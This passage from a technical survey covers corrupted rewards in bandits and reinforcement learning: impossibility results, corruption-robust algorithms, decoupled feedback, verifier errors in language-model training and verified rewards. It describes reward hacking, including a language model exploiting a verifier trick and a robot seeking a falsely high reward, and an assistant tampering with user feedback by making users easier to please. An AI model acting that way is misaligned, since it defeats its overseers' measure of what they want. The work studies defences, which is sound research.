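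This can happen only if at least two arms are corrupt. The assumption about plentiful rewards implies that at least one arm is worth 1, since otherwise all six arms would fall below some δ smaller than 1. If arm six were the only corrupt arm, the best of the others would be worth 5/6 and no arm would be worth 1, which contradicts the assumption. So with these readings and at most one corrupt arm, the maximiser would be right to choose arm six.

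One might expect the Bayesian learner to avoid the trap. But once it has pulled every arm, it has seen all the readings it will ever see. It calculates the expected true reward of each arm given those readings and settles on the arm with the highest. Everitt and colleagues show that for any choice it makes, the class contains an environment with the same readings in which that choice is as bad as possible:

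- If it settles on any of arms two to six, let that arm be worth 1/6 and arm one be worth 1, with all the other readings correct.
- If it settles on arm one, let all the readings be correct.

The regret is 5/6 per round in each case. With n arms the same construction gives a regret of 1 − 1/n.

When any corruption was possible, this same expression, 1 − 1/n, was the lowest regret that any policy could guarantee. In the six-arm problem it equals 5/6, which is the largest regret possible. Uniform choice does much better, collecting 21/36 per round in both columns of the table and losing 5/12. The extra assumptions therefore help a learner that spreads its choices, but the two optimising learners gain almost nothing from them.

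For the Bayesian learner, the theorem also requires a condition on the prior. In at least one environment, one arm must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others after the learner has seen every arm's reading. Otherwise, the learner might be indifferent between arms, and its regret would depend on how it breaks the tie.

Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors satisfy the condition (the exceptions have measure zero), though some highly uniform priors may not. They also require the prior to give every environment in the class a positive probability, so the Bayesian learner fails even though it did not rule out the true environment at the start.

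### What a good prior buys

The natural objection is that worst-case regret is too harsh a standard. Designers know something about how sensors fail and which scores are easy to exploit. If they put this knowledge into the prior, an environment in which everything has gone wrong should have a low probability, and the learner can reasonably accept a large loss there.

This is right as far as averages go. If environments really occur as often as the prior predicts, the Bayesian learner collects at least as much true reward on average as any other policy, because that is what it maximises. Suppose the designers know that the six-arm bandit is one of the two in the table, and that all readings are correct with probability h. The expected true rewards of the three arms worth considering are

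- arm six: h + (1 − h)/6,
- arm five: 5/6,
- arm one: h/6 + (1 − h).

The learner chooses arm six if h is above 0.8, arm five if h is between 0.2 and 0.8, and arm one if h is below 0.2. At h = 0.9 it chooses arm six and loses 0.1 × 5/6 ≈ 0.083 per round on average, half of what it would lose on arm five. At h = 0.5 it chooses arm five and loses 1/6 per round for certain, whereas it would lose about 0.42 per round on average with arm six.

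Both results depend on the designers knowing that arm five is honest and on h being correct. If the learner starts with h = 0.9 but the corrupt case occurs half the time, it chooses arm six and loses about 0.42 per round on average.

In an ordinary bandit problem, more data usually corrects a poor prior. Suppose an honest arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the learner thinks the average is either 0.5 or 0.6, with odds of nine to one in favour of 0.5. If 1,000 pulls give 600 ones, that result is over 500 million times more likely with an average of 0.6 than 0.5, so the original odds hardly matter any more.

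For two hypotheses H1 and H2, Bayes' rule is

posterior odds = [ P(data | H1) / P(data | H2) ] × prior odds.

In the six-arm bandit, the honest and the corrupt environment would both produce the observed readings with certainty, so the ratio in brackets is always 1. A learner that starts with a probability of 0.9 therefore stays at 0.9, whether or not that starting value was justified.

Econometricians face the same problem when their data are compatible with a range of values for the quantity they want to estimate. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains that as data accumulate, the posterior distribution concentrates on the set of values that the data allow. Within that set, the distribution's shape can still depend on the prior, however much data there is. In the bandit, this set contains every assignment of true rewards that some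 permitted corruption could have turned into the observed readings.

Some designs try to avoid this problem by inferring the true reward from richer evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) has a robot treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. The robot infers which true rewards could have led the designer to write that function, then plans to avoid states where those rewards differ. To link the written reward to the true one, the method assumes that the designer was approximately optimal at choosing a reward for a known problem. If that assumption is correct, the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't apply to the robot.

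Evidence from human behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way as a reward reading. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, pictured here as two rooms. When the robot waits in room two, it always sees the human make the move that favours staying there, but half the time the state changes to room one. This could mean that the human prefers room two but the move works only half the time. It could also mean that the human prefers room one and is trying to get there, which also works half the time, and that the robot's perception in room two is faulty.

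Both explanations predict the same observations with the same frequencies. If the robot considers faulty perception less likely, it concludes that the human prefers room two, and the robot stays there permanently. If the human actually prefers room one, the robot's regret is as large as possible.

A more ambitious version of the objection relies on a prior that doesn't depend on anyone's guess about sensors, usually Occam's razor, which gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine this prior for an agent that tries to infer a human's reward function by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so the agent must also infer a *planner*, the procedure that turns the person's reward function into behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given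 a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to a reward channel with arbitrary corruption, and adopt Everitt and colleagues' bound of half the maximum regret.

They then measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. If a planner p and a reward function R explain the behaviour, so do −p and −R, which describe a person who wants the opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. Reversing both makes the program only slightly longer, so simplicity barely distinguishes the human's reward function from its negative. Another of the simplest explanations is that the person has no preferences and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.

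These results hold for programming languages that can express the reversal and similar operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that explanations people would find reasonable are more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this by noting how much detail a realistic account of human biases needs.

In a bandit, the simplest hypothesis is probably that every reading is correct, since this requires no corruption function. Preferring simple hypotheses doesn't help with reward hacking, because a learner that accepts this one will pull the arm with the highest reading, even if that reading is corrupt. For the household robot, the simplest hypothesis is that standing in the shower really is worth 1.

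People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that designers would have to build some of them into the agent.

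## How much corruption can a standard bandit algorithm absorb?

In Everitt and colleagues' model, a corrupt arm gives a wrong reading every time the learner pulls it. Most research on corrupted bandits assumes instead that errors are occasional, so accurate readings eventually outweigh them. Under that assumption, some algorithms have regret almost as low as they would without corruption.

### A budget for corruption

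*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives click fraud as an example of corrupted rewards. A website chooses which advert to show and earns money when a visitor clicks. Most visitors behave predictably, but a competitor's bots might repeatedly load an advert without clicking, which makes it look unpopular.

In their model, each arm a has an honest random reward r_t(a) in round t. An adversary sees these rewards, as well as the probability with which the learner will pull each arm, and can replace any reward with another number between 0 and 1. The learner then draws an arm and sees only the resulting reading, r-hat_t(a). Because the adversary can do anything within its budget, the guarantees also cover accidental errors of the same total size. The *corruption budget* C is an upper limit on

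Σ_t max_a | r-hat_t(a) − r_t(a) |.

Each round adds to C the largest change made to any arm's reward, even if the learner pulls a different arm. (C is a number here, not the corruption function of the earlier sections.) If bots hide one click in each of 50 rounds, they add 50 to C.

Even a small corruption budget can make standard algorithms fail. *Active arm elimination* pulls the arms in rotation and puts a confidence interval around each arm's average observed reward. When one arm's interval lies entirely below another's, the algorithm permanently drops the lower arm.

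Suppose two arms are worth 0.9 and 0.8, there are T = 1,000,000 rounds, and the confidence interval after k pulls extends √(ln T / k) to either side of the average. If the first 87 readings of the better arm are all corrupted to 0, the algorithm eliminates that arm. This takes about 78 units of corruption, and the learner then loses 0.1 in every remaining round, or almost 100,000 in total. Deliberate poisoning exploits this weakness. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) cites attacks that cause regret linear in T by contaminating a number of observations that is logarithmic in T or even smaller.

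### Elimination at several speeds

If C is known, the algorithm can allow for the corruption by widening its confidence intervals. C units of corruption can shift the average of k readings by at most C/k, so Lykouris and colleagues add C/k to each side. The best arm then survives with high probability, but the algorithm takes longer to eliminate bad arms even if no corruption occurs.

Running two copies of the elimination procedure avoids most of this loss. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. Because the slow copy is used in only a random sample of the rounds, it receives at most one unit of corruption on average. When the slow copy eliminates an arm, the fast copy must eliminate it too.

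If C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies:

1. In each round, it selects copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and gives any leftover probability to copy 1.
2. The selected copy pulls the arm it has pulled least among those it has not eliminated, and updates only its own averages.
3. If this copy eliminates an arm, all the faster copies eliminate it as well.
4. If the selected copy has no arms left, the learner pulls an arm that a slower copy still retains.

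For C = 1,000, copy 10 is slow enough, because the learner selects it about once in 1,024 rounds. The faster copies may have discarded the best arm and settled on a bad one, but copy 10 will eventually eliminate the bad arm for them too.

This takes a while. To recognise an arm whose true reward is Δ below the best, copy 10 needs about 1/Δ² readings of it, ignoring logarithms. It gets roughly one reading of any kind every C rounds and divides its readings among n arms, so it may need n·C/Δ² rounds. The learner can lose Δ in each of them, which adds up to n·C/Δ. The full bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is of order

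Σ [ n·C·log(nT/δ) + log T ] · log(nT/δ) / Δ(a),

where the sum runs over all arms except the best and Δ(a) is the gap between arm a and the best arm.

### What a unit of corruption costs

Later algorithms reduce the cost of each unit. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, divide the rounds into epochs of increasing length. Their algorithm never eliminates an arm permanently. It pulls each arm in proportion to 1/Δ², using the gaps it estimated in the epoch just before, so weak-looking arms still get a few pulls and old errors drop out of the estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is of order

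n·C + Σ (log T / Δ(a)) · log( (n/δ)·log T ).

The factor n comes from a single bad epoch. If the adversary spends its whole budget on making the arms look equal, the next epoch is much longer and gives every arm about C pulls. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, prevent this by fixing the epoch lengths in advance and giving the spare pulls to the arm that looked best. Their expected regret is of order

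C + Σ log(T)·log(nT)/Δ(a) + n·log(1/Δ)·log(n/Δ)/Δ,

where Δ without an argument is the smallest gap. The best bound in their comparison, which they credit to Zimmert and Seldin (2021) and Jin and colleagues (2024), is C + Σ log(T)/Δ(a). Those algorithms solve an optimisation problem in every round, so they are slower to run.

*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) analyses a simpler algorithm that only adjusts the probability of choosing each arm after each reading. Its regret is of order n·log(T)/Δ + C/Δ. Liu, Wang and Fang call this asymptotically optimal, which is right if the gap Δ is a fixed constant. But when Δ is small, C/Δ is much larger than C.

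In an example with ten arms and a million rounds, one arm is worth 0.9 and the others 0.8. A learner that always picks a wrong arm loses 100,000. For C = 100, the table gives the part of each bound that depends on corruption, without constants and logarithms.

| Result | Corruption term | Value for C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | n·C·Σ 1/Δ(a) | 90,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | n·C | 1,000 |
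| Liu and colleagues | C/Δ | 1,000 |
| Hu and Chen | C | 100 |

No algorithm can avoid regret that grows linearly in C. Lykouris and colleagues point out that if two arms are worth 1 and 0, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess between them and loses C/2 on average. Gupta and colleagues give a similar example in which the adversary swaps the two rewards at random, and note that the linear lower bound holds for C up to T/2 even if the learner knows C.

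EXP3's regret grows only with √T however the rewards behave, but this guarantee is consistent with the result above because it measures regret using the observed rewards. In the swapping example, each arm has an observed reward of 1 in half the rounds, so EXP3 has little regret by that measure while losing about half the available true reward.

The distinction between observed and true reward also matters when comparing papers. Lykouris and colleagues state their main bound in observed reward, but the two measures differ by at most C, so the bound has the same form for true reward. Liu and colleagues likewise add C to some published bounds that appear to grow only with √C.

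### When a fixed share of readings is wrong

A budget limits the total size of the errors. Another approach, *ε-contamination*, which goes back to Peter Huber's work in 1964, limits how often they occur. Each reading comes from the arm's true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from any distribution with probability ε.

The motivating example in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) is a bee-keeper who compares treatments by counting dead mites by hand. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100, their standard deviation would be 10, but it was over 200 in the data the paper cites. Occasional gross counting errors could partly explain this.

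Averages are sensitive to gross errors. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) gives the example of a survey of academic salaries that range from zero to a million dollars. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, they can move the average by about 100,000 dollars.

The median is usually much more stable. Suppose 10 of 101 readings are corrupt and enormous. The median is the 51st smallest reading, which is also the 51st smallest of the 91 honest readings. Without the corrupt readings it would have been the 46th, so the corruption moves it only five places, however large the false readings are. But if 51 of the readings are corrupt, the adversary can put the median anywhere.

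The limit of one half applies to every method, including the median. Suppose arm A's honest readings follow distribution P, arm B's follow Q, and half of each arm's readings are corrupt. The corrupt readings from A could follow Q, and those from B could follow P. Both arms would then produce the same equal mixture of P and Q, so no amount of data would reveal which arm is better.

A smaller ε can still be too large for the gap between the arms. Agrawal and colleagues calculate the limit for rewards that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If all the corrupt readings are very high, the median rises until half of all readings lie below it. It therefore rises by x, where

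(1 − ε)·Φ(x) = 1/2

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An adversary can raise a poor arm's median by x and lower the best arm's by the same amount. The gap in true reward must therefore be greater than

Δ_min = 2x = 2·Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − ε)) ).

| Share of corrupt readings (ε) | Gap that the arms must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 |
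| 0.4 | 1.93 |
| 0.49 | 4.12 |

A different estimator doesn't lower this limit. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when the gap is at most Δ_min, some corruption gives the two arms' readings the same distribution. When the gap is larger, their median-based algorithm, CRIMED, achieves regret that grows with log T. CRIMED needs ε as an input, and they show that without a known bound on ε, a learner cannot construct a valid confidence interval for an arm's true mean.

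In one experiment with CRIMED, three arms had true means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5, and one corrupt reading in a hundred. The corrupt readings were around 10 for the two worse arms and around −20 for the best. This shifts the mean readings to about 0.89, 0.99 and 0.79, so the best arm appears to be the worst. The regret of an algorithm based on averages grew linearly, while CRIMED's grew logarithmically. The gaps of 0.1 between the arms were well above the required minimum, about 0.013 for this standard deviation.

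Medians matter less when rewards must lie between 0 and 1, because contamination can then shift an average by at most ε. Gupta and colleagues show that a standard elimination algorithm loses about ε·T more in this case. If 1% of readings are corrupt, the extra loss is on the order of 100 over 10,000 rounds.

### An error in every round

If arm ten in the ten-arm example is worth 0.1 but still reads 1.0, its reading is 0.9 too high in each of 10,000 rounds, so C = 9,000. The best arm is worth 0.9 and none is worth less than 0.1, so no policy's regret can exceed 8,000. A regret bound of 9,000 therefore rules out no policy, not even pulling arm ten in every round. The bound of Gupta and colleagues, with its term n·C, allows a regret of 90,000.

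The same thing happens whenever each arm's error is fixed. If b is the largest error on any arm, then

C = b·T,

and a bound linear in C is also linear in T. It is still useful if b is small. With b = 0.01, C is only 100 over 10,000 rounds. But in that case a learner that simply trusts the readings loses at most 2b = 0.02 per round anyway.

The positive results don't contradict the impossibility theorems, because they are informative only if C is small compared with T. With the reversed sensor, every reading is wrong by 1, so C = T and the lower bound of C/2 becomes T/2. The No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues gives the same bound for two arms.

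Running a copy of the elimination procedure less often reduces its share of corrupt readings only if the corruption runs out while the copy is still collecting data. Arm ten reads 1.0 every time, so every copy calculates an average of 1.0 for it, however rarely it runs. The epochs of Gupta and colleagues let the learner discard old errors, but the same error recurs in the latest epoch. Taking the median doesn't help either, because the median of arm ten's readings is also 1.0.

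One could count only the errors that the learner observes. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study an adversary that sees which arm the learner has picked before changing its reward. For arms described by d features, the regret bound still contains a term of order d·C, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. If the learner pulls arm ten N times, the observed corruption is 0.9·N and the regret from those pulls is 0.8·N. A bound proportional to C is therefore compatible with any N, including 10,000.

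The contamination model doesn't help either, because it requires that fewer than half of each arm's readings be wrong, and all of arm ten's are. This holds even if the learner pulls all ten arms equally often, so that only a tenth of its readings overall are wrong.

Suppose a program that checks a language model's answers accepts one wrong answer in a hundred. If these mistakes are random, a robust algorithm can tolerate them. If the program instead accepts every answer that uses a certain trick, the error rate may also be one in a hundred at first, because the model rarely uses the trick. Using the trick is then like pulling arm ten, whose reading is wrong every time. As training makes the trick more common, the error rate rises, and more readings from the same program cannot correct it. The developers need another source of information, such as verified rewards.

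## When does feedback about other options reveal the true reward?

In an ordinary bandit, the learner gets information about an arm only by pulling it. If the observed reward is far too high, pulling other arms won't reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues call such options *self-observing*, and propose letting the learner get evidence about an option while it is at a different one. For example, the household robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything.

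### Reports and observation graphs

Everitt and colleagues add this possibility to their model as *decoupled feedback*. In a CRMDP, the agent observes only the reward of its current state. With decoupled feedback, an agent in state s sees a randomly drawn state s' together with

r-hat_s(s'),

which is the reward of s' as reported in s. The report is a blank, written #, if the agent cannot learn about s' from s.

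In a bandit, this means the learner pulls arm i, earns r(i), which it may not see, and receives a report r-hat_i(j) on some arm j. An ordinary bandit is the special case where the report is blank whenever i and j differ.

The true reward may be nonzero even when the agent can't observe it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. The paper's agent assumes the worst about an action whose outcome is still unknown after enough exploration.

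An *observation graph* has a dot for each arm and an arrow from arm i to arm j if pulling i can produce a report on j. In an ordinary bandit, the only arrows are loops from each arm back to itself. If pulling any one of three arms can produce a report on every arm, the graph has nine arrows, three of them pointing at each arm.

An arm now counts as corrupt if any report the learner receives when pulling it is wrong. The other arms give only correct reports or blanks, whichever arm the reports describe, and at most q arms are corrupt. This definition fits a faulty sensor. When water gets into the robot's circuits in the shower, it distorts every report the robot receives there, whether about showering or about cakes.

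### When a majority vote is enough

Everitt and colleagues prove that the learner can find the true reward of arm j if it can observe j from an arm known to be safe, or from more than 2q arms.

A report from a safe arm is correct by definition. If j has no report from a safe arm, it has reports from at least 2q + 1 arms. At most q of these reports are wrong, so the majority give the correct value, r(j).

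The learner still has to collect the reports. Everitt and colleagues bound the expected number of steps by

4 · D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³,

where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states, and D is the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart. For a ten-armed bandit, D is 1 and the bound is 400,000. It is so large because it also has to cover mazes. In the bandit, a learner that pulls arms at random sees each of the 100 pairs of pulled arm and reported arm equally often, and expects to have seen them all after about 519 rounds.

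In a three-arm example, at most one arm is corrupt. The true rewards are 0.3, 0.8 and 0, and arm three is the corrupt one.

| Arm pulled | Report on arm one | Report on arm two | Report on arm three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Two | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Three | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |

Every arm has three observers, which is more than 2q = 2, so the majority reading for each arm is its true reward, and the learner chooses arm two. An ordinary learner sees only each arm's reading of its own reward. These readings are 0.3, 0.8 and 1, and if the learner trusts them, it chooses arm three and loses 0.8 per round.

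The reports also show that arm three is corrupt. Because q is 1, arms one and two must be uncorrupted, so the learner can trust everything else they report, even about a fourth arm that only arm one reports on. Everitt and colleagues mention that a learner can exclude corrupt states step by step like this, so slightly weaker conditions are enough.

A further theorem concerns the Bayesian learner that failed in the six-armed bandit. Under the same conditions on observers, its average regret tends to zero:

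lim (1/t) · Regret(t) = 0 as t → ∞.

The proof compares the Bayesian learner with a simpler policy, which collects reports until it knows every true reward and then uses a standard algorithm for known rewards. In a ten-armed bandit with reports on all pairs, the simpler policy's expected regret is at most about 519, however long it plays. The Bayesian learner minimises regret averaged over its prior, so its average can't exceed the simpler policy's. But it eventually would if the learner's regret grew in proportion to t in any environment with positive prior probability. The Bayesian learner's failure in the six-armed bandit therefore came from a lack of evidence rather than a flaw in its reasoning.

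### Two observers

Having more than 2q observers is sufficient but not necessary. In an example by Everitt and colleagues, two states, which we can treat as arms, are each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt (q = 1). Both arms report that arm one is worth 0 and arm two is worth 1. If either value were wrong, both arms would be corrupt. The reported values must therefore be true, although each arm has only 2q = 2 observers.

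Suppose the two arms give different reports. At least one arm reports both rewards correctly, so one of the two reports is true, but the learner can't tell which. This is often harmless. If one arm reports (0, 1) and the other (1, 1), arm two is worth 1 either way. The harmful case is (0, 1) against (1, 0), where the learner cannot guarantee a loss below 0.5 per round, just as with the reversed sensor.

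In the original example, an ordinary learner would see only that arm one reads 0 and arm two reads 1. If at most one arm is corrupt, the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), but not (1, 0). Arm two is at least as good as arm one in all three cases, so the learner can pull it forever without regret, although it never learns the true rewards.

### Rewards, actions, stories and evaluations

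Everitt and colleagues apply their conditions to four ways in which an agent might learn what people value.

- *Ordinary reward.* Each state has one observer, itself. Unless the state is known to be safe, the condition 1 > 2q holds only if q is 0, so there must be no corruption at all.
- *Human actions.* In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches a person who knows the true reward and infers it from what they do. An action mostly reveals how the person ranks the states they could reach next, so a state may have fewer than 2q observers.
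- *Stories.* News reports, novels and fairy tales convey values, can describe any state, and can reach the agent in many places. More than 2q observers is realistic.
- *Occasional careful evaluation.* A person assesses a situation while the agent is back in the laboratory, so the evaluation can come from a safe state.

They conclude that ordinary reward and human actions are unlikely to solve sensory corruption completely, but that stories and careful evaluation can under "reasonably realistic assumptions". They expect agents that combine several of these sources to be safest, and note that people also learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

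The conclusion about human actions bears on a disagreement that Everitt and colleagues had encountered at conferences. Some researchers thought an agent of this type was safe because it treats what it sees as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt it. Others thought it was as vulnerable as an ordinary reinforcement learner. The earlier two-room example supports the second view, since all the evidence about the person's preference came from the room where the robot's perception might be faulty. The example is fairly contrived, though, and Everitt and colleagues accept that these agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

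The conclusion about stories seems too optimistic, because the theorem counts the places where the robot hears a story but doesn't account for who wrote it. If a robot reads the same book in twenty rooms, the repeated readings can help guard against faulty sensors, but any mistake in the book will appear in all twenty.

### When every source makes the same mistake

If the CoastRunners boat could get a report on the lagoon from anywhere on the course, and every report used the game's score, all the reports would rate the lagoon as excellent. In the theorem's terms, every state is corrupt and neither condition holds, but the learner would see no conflict among the reports. Everitt and colleagues point out that without a limit on corruption, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way. They also say that misjudgements by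 human evaluators probably need different assumptions from those for faulty sensors.

How much a vote helps depends on whether the voters make their mistakes independently. If five people each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving an arm, and their mistakes are independent, a majority wrongly approves it about 0.9% of the time. If all five rely on the same misleading manual and err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as one person alone.

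Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study an extreme case in which all the evidence comes from one source. Their language models are rewarded by a verifier, an automatic check such as a set of code tests, which accepts every correct answer but may also accept wrong ones. They compare a world in which all accepted answers are correct with one in which some are wrong, and show that the complete training record has the same probability distribution in both. An alarm based on this record therefore goes off equally often whether or not the verifier is accepting wrong answers, and running the verifier more often doesn't help.

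Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For any labelling method and any accepted answer, Moya and colleagues find a possible world that fits the record and in which the method mislabels that answer with probability at least one half. They also prove that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones.

Like the No Free Lunch theorem, these results allow almost any pattern of errors. Someone familiar with programs written to cheat the tests may well recognise one, but that knowledge comes from outside the verifier's record.

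### The price of finding out

A learner can choose well without knowing every reward, as the two-arm example showed. Partial monitoring, the framework used earlier to classify arbitrary corruption as hopeless, studies how much the learner needs to find out and how much regret it incurs in doing so. A partial monitoring game has two tables, one giving the loss for each combination of action and outcome and the other giving the symbol the learner sees. The learner knows both tables but sees only the symbols during play.

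*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completes the proof that every finite game of this type is trivial, easy, hard or hopeless. In its example of a hopeless game, two actions always give the same symbol. This is in effect the two-armed bandit whose sensor may be reversed.

Adding an action that reveals the outcome makes the game learnable. In the spam filter example, the filter can mark an email as spam, mark it as not spam, or answer "don't know". A wrong guess incurs a loss of 1 and a right one incurs no loss, but neither gives any feedback. Answering "don't know" incurs a loss of c and reveals the true label.

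| Cost of "don't know" | Class | Lowest worst-case regret over T emails |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | Trivial | 0 |
| 0 < c ≤ 1/2 | Easy | about √T |
| c > 1/2 | Hard | about T^(2/3) |

The boundary is at 1/2 because the better of the two guesses is wrong at most half the time. If c is above 1/2, "don't know" is never the best action, so the filter uses it only to learn. If c is below 1/2, "don't know" is the best action when spam and genuine email are about equally common, which is also when information is most needed.

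The power of 2/3 comes from a simple balance. After m labels, the filter knows the share of spam to within about 1/√m, so it may lose that much on each of the T emails. Its total loss is roughly

m + T/√m,

which is smallest when m is around T^(2/3). For a million emails, that means about 10,000 labels and a further loss of about 10,000 from mistakes, ignoring constants. The balance only arises because the outcomes vary. If a sensor is either reversed for the whole run or not at all, the learner needs to ask once.

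The formal criterion for learnability concerns differences between losses. Two actions a and b are *globally observable* if there is a function v of the action taken and the symbol seen such that, for every outcome i,

Σ_k v(k, symbol for action k and outcome i) = loss(a, i) − loss(b, i).

To compare marking an email as spam with marking it as not spam, let v be −1 when the filter answers "don't know" and sees the label "spam", +1 when it sees "not spam", and 0 otherwise. The sum is then −1 for spam and +1 for genuine email, as required. Roughly, if the learner can compare two close competitors for best action using only those actions or ones that tie with them, the game is also *locally observable*, and therefore easy. With c above 1/2, the filter has to use a third, worse action to make the comparison.

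*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends efficient algorithms for easy and hard games to situations with contexts. In one example, a service answers questions with a cheap language model or pays to consult an expensive one. It finds out whether the cheap model's answer was right only if it consults the expensive model. This game is easy because consulting the expensive model is the best action for difficult questions. Balagopalan and colleagues assume that the expensive model is correct. If both models make the same mistake, their answers agree, and the service learns not to pay for the expensive model on that sort of question.

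A related theory uses the same graphs as decoupled feedback, but with truthful reports. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) calls an arm *strongly observable* if it has a loop to itself or arrows from all the other arms. For a fixed graph, the lowest worst-case regret grows as √T if all arms are strongly observable, as T^(2/3) if every arm has at least one incoming arrow but some are not strongly observable, and in proportion to T if some arm has no incoming arrow. For the T^(2/3) class, *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (Lee and Yoo, 2026) gives a fast algorithm whose regret falls to the order of log T when the losses come from fixed distributions.

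An ordinary bandit has a loop on every arm, so it belongs to the easiest class of Alon and colleagues. Under the conditions of Everitt and colleagues, however, these loops are useless unless q is 0 or the arm is known to be safe. One arrow is enough if reports are truthful, but if they may be corrupt, the learner needs enough arrows for the truthful reports to outnumber the corrupt ones.

Alon and colleagues also consider the opposite arrangement, in which each arm reports on all the others but not on itself. In their example, a police officer hears about crimes everywhere except where the officer is standing, and so never learns whether being there prevented one. The officer's regret still grows only as √T. Each of n arms has n − 1 observers, so when rewards can be corrupted, four arms are enough to reveal the true rewards for q = 1.

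### Buying a few true rewards

Ideally, a safe observer would monitor every arm, but careful evaluation costs money. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the learner chooses in each round between a verified reading of the arm it pulls and an unverified one that may be corrupted. An attacker can change every unverified reading by any amount, so the model covers permanent errors, which the robust algorithms of the last section could not handle.

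In the ten-arm example, which has no noise, ten verified pulls reveal all the true rewards, and after that the learner always picks arm nine.

With noisy rewards, the learner has to verify each arm several times. One method by Rangi and colleagues verifies every pull until the learner is sure enough which arm is best, then pulls that arm and ignores all further readings. If Δ(a) is the gap between arm a and the best arm, its regret and the number of checks are on the order of

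Σ log T / Δ(a) and Σ log T / Δ(a)².

For ten arms, a million rounds and gaps of 0.1, this gives a regret of about 1,200 and about 12,400 checks, ignoring constants, so the learner verifies just over 1% of its pulls. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep regret at order log T with substantially fewer than log T checks.

The picture is less favourable if the designers can afford only N checks. With n arms, the worst-case regret is then at least of order

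T · √(n/N).

A thousand checks spread over ten arms give 100 per arm, too few to reliably detect gaps much smaller than 0.1. The learner may therefore lose on the order of 100,000 over a million rounds. If the designers count each check as a loss of 1, the regret plus the loss from checks is at least on the order of T^(2/3), the same rate as for the spam filter with a heavily penalized "don't know".

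Several learners can share the work of verifying rewards. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) studies a team under corruption so heavy that no algorithm can learn from the unverified readings. Learning becomes possible again if the whole team collects about n·log(T)/Δ² verified readings, where Δ is the smallest gap. When a learner recommends an arm, it can include a range for the arm's value calculated only from verified readings, so that its teammates can discard recommendations that rest on corrupted data.

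All these counts grow with the number of arms, and a language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to check each one. A check on one answer therefore has to affect how the model treats similar answers. Moya and colleagues audit answers that the verifier accepted to find out whether they are correct, then use the results to adjust the model's training. In their experiments with contextual bandits and a language model, auditing only some of the answers reduced the number of wrong answers that the verifier accepted and increased the number of correct ones. Their guarantee applies only when the correction outweighs the pressure from the verifier's reward and the audits are right.

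## Can an agent learn from feedback it is able to tamper with?

A verified reading is only useful if the learner can't tamper with it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) asks what can be done when an agent can influence every channel through which people tell it what they want. Its example is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant can earn better ratings by being useful or by making the user easier to please. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the assistant could get the user addicted to games, which would make their preferences simpler to predict and satisfy.

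Kumar and colleagues use a *corrupt feedback MDP* to model an agent that can tamper with its feedback. In each round, the agent takes an action and submits a query. The error in the answer may depend on the query and on the state the action led to. That state can include the condition of the sensor, so the model can represent an action that breaks the sensor, which a model with a fixed error for each arm could not do.

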